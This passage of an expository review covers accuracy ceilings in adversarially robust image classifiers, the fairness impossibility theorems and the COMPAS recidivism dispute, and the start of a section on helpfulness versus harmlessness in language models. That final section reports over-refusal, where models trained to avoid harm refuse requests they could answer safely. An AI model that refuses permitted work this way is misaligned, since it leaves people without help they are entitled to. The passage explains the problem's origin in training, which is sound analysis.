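Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. For a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the fitted law predicted a loss of 0.53, of which E accounted for 0.48. When losses were converted into accuracies, robust accuracy levelled off near 90 per cent.

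The law also helped them divide computing power better between model size and data. Their best model reached 73.71 per cent robust and 93.68 per cent standard accuracy, a record at the time. They estimated that reaching 90 per cent robust accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. Their best model had used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this forecast extends the curve about a billionfold. A better architecture or training method could also change the law's constants.

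To find out why a ceiling might exist, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test was 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that many of the attacks had changed what the image showed. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in an altered image of a horse, but the benchmark still accepted only "horse" as the answer.

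They classified 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because too few of the people recognised the original class with enough confidence. The language model GPT-4 also voted. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The rest showed no clear object. Excluding all 727 invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the estimate for people to 96.46 per cent.

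The two ceilings agree closely, which is suggestive, but the human study was very small and its participants were not independent. The figures also imply that participants mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so some errors probably came from the poor quality of the tiny photographs. The attack targeted the network, so 90.46 per cent does not measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them.

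These results are consistent with the finding that the classes of CIFAR-10 are well separated, because Yang and colleagues measured distances between photographs in the dataset, and the altered images are new pictures that lie between and around those photographs. The classifier in their proof would still label an altered photograph of a horse as a horse, and would count as perfectly robust, even if everyone who saw the picture called it something else.

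### When ignoring a change is the error

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this opposite kind of mistake. An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's output without changing the true class. In an invariance-based example, the true class changes but the output stays the same. For instance, an attacker can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and an overly robust classifier still labels it a 3.

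They created such examples from MNIST digits. A program searched for a similar digit of another class, shifted or rotated it slightly to align it with the original, and then changed the original's pixels to resemble it more closely, within the allowed limit. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. With a limit of 0.4 per pixel, people saw a different digit in 37 per cent of the program's images and 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

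One of the tested classifiers was mathematically proven to give the original label for at least 87 per cent of test digits, however an attacker changed them within a limit of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96 per cent of the program's examples, but it agreed with people on only 63 per cent of them and on 12 per cent of the handmade ones. An ordinary network also made many mistakes on the digits whose class had changed, but all the robust models did worse. On the program's successful examples with a limit of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time, while an adversarially trained network never did.

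Neither standard nor robust accuracy reveals this problem. All the models in that comparison labelled 99 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, and robust accuracy counts the original label as correct even when people see another digit. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a crude feature can predict the labels in a tidy dataset. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the models agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

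The distance between two images' pixels does not match the difference in their meaning. Suppose that a change of 0.3 can turn an image of a 3 into a 5, while dimming the whole image by 0.4 leaves it a 3. A classifier that ignores every change of up to 0.4 will miss the 5, and one that ignores only changes below 0.3 may fail on the dimmed 3, so no single ε is right for both. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always matches people's labels is as hard as the classification task itself, because such a distance would make it possible to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. The trade-off is therefore fundamental when the definition of robustness uses an unsuitable distance and a fixed ε, but a definition that excludes changes of class would remove it.

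The study by Bartoldson and colleagues roughly shows how much the definition matters on CIFAR-10. Their model fell 26.3 percentage points short of perfect robust accuracy, and the invalid images account for 7.3 of those points. The other 19.0 points were real errors, because the altered images still showed the original class by the study's criterion.

The losses in VanillaBench are different because they are losses of standard accuracy, which is measured on unaltered images. The definition of robustness can therefore affect them only through training. If an attack alters a training image of a horse so much that it no longer shows one, adversarial training still teaches the network to answer "horse", which may blur the boundary between classes. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary evidence that attacks during training create such images, but did not measure how much this reduces standard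 accuracy.

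## Fairness: what the impossibility theorems prove

Anyone with a table of counts can check the main assumptions in the dispute over fair risk scores, whereas the theorems about robustness rest on assumptions about images that nobody has been able to check fully.

The dispute began with COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answered a questionnaire, and the software gave them scores from 1 to 10, which the county used mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the tool for racial bias, describing its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. ProPublica matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated a score of 5 or more, which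 COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The table calls these defendants "flagged".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reoffended (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged but did not reoffend (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged but reoffended (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged and did not reoffend (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |

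Four measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Meaning | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | Share of the whole group who reoffended | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged people who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of reoffenders whom the tool did not flag | 28.0% | 47.7% |

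ProPublica objected to the last two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to score 5 or more, while the tool missed a larger share of white reoffenders. Northpointe replied that COMPAS had predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended the tool on the related ground that its scores were calibrated. Strict calibration means, for example, that in every group, 30 per cent of people with a risk score of 30 per cent have the outcome. COMPAS scores are not percentages, so Flores and colleagues tested whether people with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups, and found that they approximately did.

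Each side had a reason for its choice of measure. If a score of 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for another, judges would have an incentive to consider race when interpreting it. But if a flag adds 12 months to a sentence, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants, given the false positive rates in the table.

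Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) emphasises. Suppose that scores of 1 and 4 both count as "low risk", and that in each of two groups, 10 per cent of people with a score of 1 reoffend and 30 per cent of people with a score of 4 do. If one group has 100 people with a score of 1 and 300 with a score of 4, then 25 per cent of them reoffend. If the other group has 300 and 100, only 15 per cent do. The reoffending rate among people labelled "low risk" therefore differs between the groups, even though the rate at each score is the same. ProPublica's counts show a similar pattern, since 35 per cent of unflagged black defendants reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of unflagged white defendants.

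In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) later found a data-processing error that had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

### An identity between the four measures

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were asking for things that COMPAS could not deliver together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of reoffenders is pN, and the tool flags all of them except the share FNR:

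true positives = (1 − FNR) × pN

The positive predictive value fixes the number of false positives for each true positive. If PPV is 0.6, for example, every 6 true positives come with 4 false ones. In general:

false positives = true positives × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

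Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. It must also flag 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so the tool flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of about 17 per cent.

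With PPV fixed, the developer can lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 per cent only by missing more reoffenders, raising the false negative rate from 40 to 74 per cent. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that giving black defendants the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants would raise their false negative rate from 28 to around 70 per cent.

The identity also helps explain the gap ProPublica found. If black defendants had the same PPV and false negative rate as white defendants but kept their own base rate, their false positive rate would be 38 per cent. The difference in base rates alone would therefore produce a gap of 15 percentage points, compared with the actual gap of 21.

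ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that four groups of researchers independently found the same conflict. The headline goes too far, because unequal error rates are inevitable only if the predictive values must stay equal. The article describes how Chouldechova reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The PPV stayed at 59 per cent for white defendants but rose from 63 to 69 per cent for black defendants. That is close to the 70 per cent that the identity gives if both groups have exactly the error rates of white defendants.

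The identity does not determine how large the imbalance must be. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* gives a minimum under extra conditions on how the scores are distributed. At least one of the two gaps in error rates must be at least as large as the gap in base rates. In ProPublica's data, both error-rate gaps are about 20 percentage points, and the base-rate gap is 12.

A tool that never flags anyone wrongly avoids the conflict, even if it misses many reoffenders, because its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, therefore limits its version of the theorem to classifiers with some false positives. But the conflict returns if a low rating must also mean the same risk of reoffending in every group. With the base rates above and a false negative rate of 0.4, 29 per cent of unflagged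 people reoffend in the first group and 15 per cent in the second.

Other criteria conflict too. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) considers the ratio of people flagged to people who have the outcome. In the example above, this ratio is 1 in both groups, since the tool flags 500 people in the group where 500 reoffend and 300 in the group where 300 reoffend. The false positive rates still differ, and so do the shares of unflagged people who reoffend.

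### The theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity concerns a yes-or-no prediction. Many tools give a probability instead and leave the decision to a judge or doctor. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions for such scores:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People without the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
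- People with the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

The last two conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof starts by adding up the scores. If ten people each have a score of 0.3, their scores add up to 3, and calibration means that 3 of them are expected to have the outcome. The same holds for every other score, so the total of all scores in a group equals the number of people with the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Dividing the total by the size of the group gives:

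(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to:

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Each group therefore has its own straight line of possible values for x and y. With a base rate of 0.5, x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 0.3, x = 3/7 × (1 − y). If reoffenders average a score of 0.6 in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 0.4 in the first group and about 0.17 in the second. The two lines meet only at y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who will reoffend scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

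Perfect prediction is possible only if people with the same recorded information always have the same outcome. The other exception, equal base rates, makes the two lines identical. A developer can then meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, although such a score does not help a judge tell one person from another.

Meeting the conditions approximately is hardly easier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score close to meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. If the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3, calibration is exact, and the average scores of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders may each differ by up to 10 per cent between the groups, reoffenders must still average at least 0.925 in the first group and 0.84 in the second. COMPAS was a much weaker predictor. According to ProPublica, its scores correctly ordered a random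 pair of defendants by risk about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### Keeping only one of the error conditions

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines a compromise that keeps calibration but equalises only one kind of error. This is sometimes possible, but the method is unattractive.

Suppose that the base rates are again 0.5 and 0.3, and that non-reoffenders have average scores of 0.25 in the first group and 0.15 in the second. By the equation above, reoffenders must average 0.75 and 0.65. If the developer cannot improve predictions for the first group, they can equalise the average scores of non-reoffenders only by making predictions worse for the second. Under the method that Pleiss and colleagues propose, the developer picks two thirds of the second group at random and replaces their scores with the base rate of 0.3.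 This preserves calibration, because 30 per cent of a random selection from that group reoffend. Non-reoffenders in the second group now average 0.25, as in the first.

However, reoffenders in the second group now have an average score of only 0.42, so the gap between the groups on that measure grows from 0.10 to 0.33. Most people in the second group also have a score that doesn't depend on anything known about them. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated score meeting the condition has lower error rates.

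The compromise can also be impossible. In the earlier example, non-reoffenders averaged 0.4 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. Even if the developer gives everyone in the second group the same score of 0.3, the average for its non-reoffenders rises only to 0.3, still below 0.4. Pleiss and colleagues had this problem when they tried to equalise the average scores of black and white non-reoffenders in the COMPAS data. With data on income, they could equalise one kind of error between men and women, but this widened the gap in the other. The compromise did little harm only on a heart-disease dataset, where they equalised a weighted sum of both errors between middle-aged adults and seniors, and the two groups had been almost equal on that measure from the start.

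Pleiss and colleagues also prove that calibration is incompatible with any two different conditions of this kind unless prediction is perfect. In their approximate version, small departures from the conditions allow only small errors, but the bound on those errors is too loose to mean much in practice. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, it allows error rates up to 38,416 times the permitted difference between the groups. Pleiss and colleagues say they did not intend the bound to be tight.

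### Why a better method cannot remove the conflict

The conflict between fairness criteria follows from their definitions by arithmetic, so finding its cause takes no experiments, unlike finding the cause of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. A larger model or more computing power changes the numbers in the table, but any new table obeys the same identity. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to human decision-makers. A panel of judges who estimated each defendant's risk would face the same conflict.

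The conflict arises whenever base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Both conditions are common and easy to verify. The trade-off is therefore fundamental as long as the definitions and base rates stay the same.

More informative data can reduce the conflict. If reoffenders' scores average 0.6 in both groups, the average scores of non-reoffenders differ by 0.23 in the example above. If better records raise the reoffenders' average to 0.9, the difference falls to 0.06. For this reason, Pleiss and colleagues regard better predictions for black defendants as the most useful improvement to a tool like COMPAS. The difference reaches zero only when prediction is perfect, which is not realistic when predicting what people will do over the next two years.

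Base rates can also change, and they depend on what the records count. The COMPAS data record arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often, the recorded base rates can differ even when the true rates of offending are equal. The theorem holds for whichever outcome the table counts, but it does not establish whether that outcome is the right one to use.

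### A separate claim about accuracy

The impossibility theorems show that fairness criteria can conflict with each other. They do not show that a fair tool must be less accurate. Whether it must be depends on the fairness criterion.

Calibration need not reduce accuracy. *Classification* explains that the best possible score, the true probability of the outcome given everything known about a person, is automatically calibrated in every group that the data can identify. Equalising error rates, however, usually makes predictions worse for some people than they could be, because the best possible predictor generally has different error rates in groups with different base rates.

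But a tool in use may be far from the best possible one. ProPublica's cutoff classified 63.8 per cent of black defendants correctly. If their error rates had matched those of white defendants, the figure would have been 64.1 per cent. Equal error rates would not have reduced accuracy here, because the cutoff did not maximise accuracy for black defendants.

Meeting the fairness criteria can also reduce accuracy when the criteria are compatible. Suppose two groups both have a reoffending rate of 0.5. The first group's records are informative, so half its members have a score of 0.9 and half have 0.1. The second group's records are less informative, so half its members have a score of 0.6 and half have 0.4. All the scores are calibrated, but the average score for reoffenders is 0.82 in the first group and 0.52 in the second. Because the base rates are equal, a developer could meet all three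 of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions by making the first group's scores less informative, but this would reduce accuracy.

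## Fairness: whether the theorems matter in practice and in ethics

Researchers accept the arithmetic of the impossibility theorems but disagree about what follows from it. The theorems rule out exact equality, so near equality may be good enough. They apply to a single set of predictions, so it may help to apply one criterion to the scores and another to the decisions. Some philosophers deny that fairness ever required most of the criteria. Other critics would rather change the base rates than choose between criteria.

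### Tolerating small differences

A court that wants equal error rates would probably accept rates of 20 and 22 per cent. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) therefore let each measure differ between groups by a small margin. They counted the solutions to Chouldechova's identity on a grid of whole percentages, across many pairs of base rates. The count rose from 3,640 with no margin to 199,314 with a margin of 10 percentage points. With a margin of 5 points, solutions were plentiful when the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

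Suppose a tool is applied to the same two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. It flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders in the first group and 180 of the 300 in the second, so it misses 40 per cent of reoffenders in both. It also flags 50 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group and 35 of the 700 in the second. The predictive values are then 86 and 84 per cent, and the false positive rates are 10 and 5 per cent. These three measures each differ by at most 5 percentage points between the groups, yet the tool flags non-reoffenders in the first group twice as often as in the second, about the ratio that ProPublica objected to.

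The margin does little to narrow the gap for a weaker tool, such as the earlier one with false positive rates of 40 and 17 per cent. If the second group's predictive value and false negative rate each fall by 5 points, its false positive rate rises only to 23 per cent, leaving a gap of 17 points.

Bell and colleagues also derive an exact formula for a related problem, in which overall accuracy replaces the predictive value. If γ is the margin and g is the gap in base rates, and g is at least 2γ, then the share of all possible pairs of error rates that meet the three conditions is:

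share = 4γ/g − 4γ²/g²

With a margin of 5 points, the share is 100 per cent when the base rates are 10 points apart, 75 per cent at 20 points and 44 per cent at 40 points. But a tool can have equal accuracy and equal error rates across groups even without a margin. A tool that misclassifies 20 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of non-reoffenders is 80 per cent accurate in any group, whatever the base rate. The formula therefore has little bearing on the conflict between ProPublica and Northpointe.

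The researchers then turned to five real datasets, on school exams in Ukraine, students in Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes in Bangladesh and living conditions in New York. For each outcome and each way of dividing people into groups, a program looked for a list of people to select, of a given length, that would nearly equalise both error rates and the predictive value. It had to include 30 per cent errors in each list. The program succeeded for at least one length in 29 of 32 cases. These are some of the results:

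| Outcome | Groups | Base rates | Gap in points | List lengths that worked (share of all people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths exam | Female, male | 30.9%, 31.3% | 0.3 | All |
| Maths exam | Urban, rural | 28.1%, 39.9% | 11.8 | 5–90% |
| Travel time to work | Four racial groups | 48.5% to 69.2% | 20.6 | 5–55% |
| Diabetes | Male, female | 44.8%, 90.1% | 45.3 | 5–10% |
| Ukrainian exam | Female, male | 4.3%, 10.7% | 6.4 | None |
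| German exam | Urban, rural | 8.6%, 27.0% | 18.4 | None |

Wider gaps generally left fewer workable lengths, but rare outcomes caused problems even when the gap was small. The largest gap is at least as wide when people are divided by both race and sex as when they are divided by either alone, so the task is usually harder.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the program had access to the outcomes, so it could choose exactly which mistakes to make. A bank does not know who will default when it grants a loan. The experiment proves that suitable lists exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model to find one.

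### Separate requirements for scores and decisions

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, keep exact equality but apply the criteria to different things. They require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the decisions that follow when everyone above a single cutoff is flagged. The theorems do not forbid this combination. Here is an example with the same two groups and a cutoff of 0.5:

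| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 of 500 | 210 of 300 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
| Score of everyone flagged | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.27 | 0.14 |

In both groups, the false positive rate is 20 per cent and the false negative rate is 30 per cent. The scores are calibrated, because each equals the share of people with that score who reoffend. The same cutoff lies between the two scores in each group, so a judge can apply it without knowing a defendant's group.

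Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a set of decisions can come from calibrated scores in this way if it meets two conditions in every group. The share of flagged people who reoffend must be at least as high as the cutoff, and the share of unflagged people who reoffend must be below it. A weak tool that flagged 60 per cent of reoffenders and 40 per cent of non-reoffenders in both groups would fail, because only 39 per cent of the flagged people in the second group would reoffend, so their calibrated scores could not all be above 0.5. More informative data makes the conditions easier to meet, while very high or very low cutoffs make them harder.

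When Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to the COMPAS data with a cutoff of 0.54, it removed the gap in error rates between black and white defendants and kept the scores calibrated. But the method has to assign some new scores at random, so two defendants with the same original score can receive different ones. It also depends on the cutoff. If a judge in the example above raised the cutoff to 0.7, the tool would still flag 70 per cent of reoffenders in the first group but none in the second. They can make the method work for a range of cutoffs, but the scores then become less accurate and fewer solutions remain.

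A second application used a national survey with more than 1,800 variables to predict whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. Those who could were counted as creditworthy. The only fairness requirement was that creditworthy people have the same chance of a loan whatever their education. For creditworthy people with at most a secondary education, the chance rose from 66 to 73 per cent, while for those with more education it fell from 80 to 73 per cent. The lender's loss, a weighted measure of its mistakes, rose by about 3 per cent. Leaving sensitive information out of the model would have raised the loss by 14 per cent and lowered both groups' chances. But the fairer method also increased lending to less educated people who could not pay, from 26 to 34 per cent of them, and a loan they cannot repay may harm them.

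Defenders of predictive parity can reply that the original conflict remains. In the two-group example, 78 per cent of flagged people in the first group reoffend, compared with 60 per cent in the second, so a judge who sees only the flag still has a reason to consider the defendant's group. The method reconciles two criteria that many people care about, but not all the criteria in the dispute.

### Whether fairness requires equal error rates

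Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines that each person receives a coin at random, and that the coins differ in how likely they are to land heads. Each coin has a label that correctly states this chance. Each person is then separately assigned at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the chance on the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

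Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land in proportion to their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm's results still differ:

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
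| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

This algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, calibration. Yet it ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant information and makes the best possible predictions. He concludes that it is perfectly fair, so none of the ten criteria it violates can be necessary for fairness. A violation may still be evidence of another problem, such as a score that depends on race.

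Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the coin example differs morally from COMPAS. Someone can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times. A court cannot estimate a defendant's chance of reoffending through repeated trials, so COMPAS judges each defendant by what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues think this may violate a person's right to be treated as an individual, and that equal error rates may be one of the conditions for making it acceptable. Equal error rates may therefore be necessary for algorithms like COMPAS even if they are unnecessary in the coin example.

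Hedden also has a version without coins. It uses any calibrated algorithm that predicts real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and assigns the people to two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but this does not make the algorithm unfair to anyone because of their room. This version weakens the objection because it can include predictions based on other people's data. The objection still has some force because, as Hedden acknowledges, a room has no history of oppression and no influence on how people live. His argument refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. Whether courts should equalise them between races needs a separate argument about the harm the errors do.

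### The case for and against calibration

Hedden finds calibration more plausible as a requirement, because it is meant to give each score the same meaning in every group. But developers often get calibration without trying. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) prove in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning* that, under reasonable conditions, a model close to the best possible predictor is also close to calibrated in each group. A calibrated score is therefore not evidence that the developer did anything to make it fair.

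Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that calibration does not give scores a common meaning, because everyone belongs to many groups. In one of her examples, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Among white people with this score, 80 per cent have the outcome, as do 80 per cent of black people, 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds with the same score, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But only 67.5 per cent of women with a score of 8 have the outcome, compared with 92.5 per cent of men, and the figure for 20-year-old white women is 70 per cent. Calibration by race does not show which of these figures applies to Emily. Developers can calibrate scores for more groups, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group.

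How much calibration matters may also depend on how people use the scores. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) compares two cases. In the first, a film service tells its users how likely they are to enjoy each film, and its scores are accurate for women but not for men. A man who watches a film because of a score of 0.6, when his real chance of enjoying it is 0.4, will on average regret the choice. The lack of calibration makes men worse off, so Loi and Heitz count it as discrimination.

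In the second case, a judge denies parole to everyone labelled "high risk". The label has equal error rates for men and women, but men with the label have a different probability of reoffending from women with the label. Loi and Heitz count only the harm to prisoners who would not have reoffended. These men and women are equally likely to stay in prison, so neither group is worse off and the lack of calibration is not discriminatory.

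This verdict depends on whose harm counts. If the judge wrongly detains 20 per cent of non-reoffenders in both groups, and the base rates of reoffending are 0.5 and 0.3, wrongful detention affects 10 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone could change the result. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen adds that people do not usually regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and sees little reason to judge algorithms differently.

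### Changing the base rates

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) argues that choosing between criteria distracts from two larger injustices: past and present discrimination has exposed black Americans to conditions that raise the risk of crime, and courts respond to high risk by locking people up. Even a perfect predictor would not fix either one. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, it would satisfy every criterion in the theorems, but courts that followed it would still jail 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other.

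Green proposes improving access to education, welfare and housing, which can reduce crime and bring groups' base rates closer together. He also proposes that courts detain fewer people and respond to high risk with support. According to Green, several jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing more reoffending.

The second kind of reform helps even if the error rates stay the same. In the earlier example, where a flag added 12 months to a sentence, black non-reoffenders served an average of 2.6 months more than white ones. If a flag added only one month, the difference would be about six days.

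But a judge must decide about today's defendants with today's base rates. Social reform may take decades, and the conflict remains until then. Green accepts that the criteria are incompatible in an unequal society and that no single reform would solve the problems of pretrial detention. He proposes to change one of the theorems' conditions and to make the remaining conflict matter less, but he has not found an exception to the theorems.

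Hedden agrees that the remedy may lie outside the model but disagrees about where the unfairness is. He argues that a fair prediction can lead to an unjust result because of the society it describes or the decision that follows. He compares this with a charge for driving into a city at busy times, which takes a larger share of poor people's incomes. The government could keep the charge and cut poor people's taxes.

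### Whether fairness reduces accuracy

None of this determines how much accuracy a tool must lose to be fair. In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani measured this loss in programmes that could help only a limited number of people. They predicted which people with a history of mental health needs would return to jail in a Kansas county, which apartment buildings in San Jose had serious safety violations, which students in El Salvador would drop out, and which American school projects would fail to raise enough money.

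The researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem, and fairness by recall, the share of all cases with the problem that the programme reached. They set a separate cutoff for each group to equalise recall while keeping the total number selected the same. They chose the cutoffs on earlier data and tested them on later data to avoid overstating the method's performance.

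Before the adjustment, recall differed widely between groups in every setting. In Kansas, the chosen models identified a 40 to 100 per cent larger share of the white people who would return to jail than of the black people who would. The adjustment made these shares nearly equal. Average precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

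For example, suppose a programme can help 500 people, and it replaces the 30 lowest-ranked people from one group with the next 30 from another. If 52 per cent of those removed and 50 per cent of those added have the problem, the list loses an average of 0.6 correct choices, or 0.12 percentage points of precision. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because places were scarce, which left many people in need just below the cutoff. They expect larger losses when a programme can help more people or when the data predict much less well for one group. Separate cutoffs may also be illegal in some settings. Green notes that a higher risk threshold for black defendants would often violate American discrimination law.

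Later results are mixed. *FAIRPLAI* (2025) reports that fairness constraints changed accuracy by at most 0.06 on five datasets, including COMPAS, and describes accuracy as stable. But a loss of 0.06, or 6 percentage points, would mean 60 more mistakes per 1,000 people. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares models that learn from many tables of data before making predictions about a new one. The two most accurate, TabICLv2 and TabPFNv2.5, were among the least fair. The paper's own model, FairTFM, has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. This trade-off is among models available in 2026, and a better model could still improve both accuracy and fairness. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a paper on property tax assessments, cites researchers who improved both on other tasks by collecting more data or by accounting for bias in the data they had.

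### When the test data are biased

Biased records can make a fair model look less accurate than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit an offence, but the police record all 40 offenders in the first group and only 20 in the second. A model that flags all 80 offenders and no one else is always right, but when tested against the police records it appears to make 20 mistakes among 200 people and scores 90 per cent. A model that flags only the recorded offenders scores 100 per cent on the same test, but its true accuracy is 90 per cent. A developer who trusted the records would conclude that treating the groups equally lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, when it actually raises accuracy by 10.

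A loss of this kind is a measurement error, and better records would remove it. Bell and colleagues cite a method by Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) that improved fairness and accuracy together. But developers cannot assume that every difference in base rates comes from bad records. Green, for example, argues that the racial difference in crime risk is a real effect of oppression as well as a result of uneven policing. To separate real differences from errors in the records, researchers need evidence from other sources, such as surveys of crime victims.

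The same problem affects studies that find almost no loss. In Kansas, Rodolfa and colleagues counted a person as needing help if they later returned to jail, which depends partly on whom the police arrest. Equal recall therefore means that the programme reaches the same share of people who return to jail in each group, but it may still reach different shares of the people who need mental health care.

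## Helpfulness and harmlessness: conflicts that come from training

Fairness criteria conflict mathematically, whatever method a developer uses. Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict by definition when someone asks for help with a crime, because no answer can both give that help and withhold it. But developers ran into a much wider conflict when models trained to avoid harm also refused or evaded requests they could have answered safely. Researchers call this over-refusal, and much of it came from what the training rewarded.

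### How training from preferences works

It is hard to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the steps of RLHF, which trains a model on such choices. Paid crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible answers at each turn and picked one. The researchers then trained a reward model, a language model that outputs a score for an answer instead of text. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer:

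probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that a worker will choose A. If A scores 2 points more, the chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the workers' choices as well as possible.

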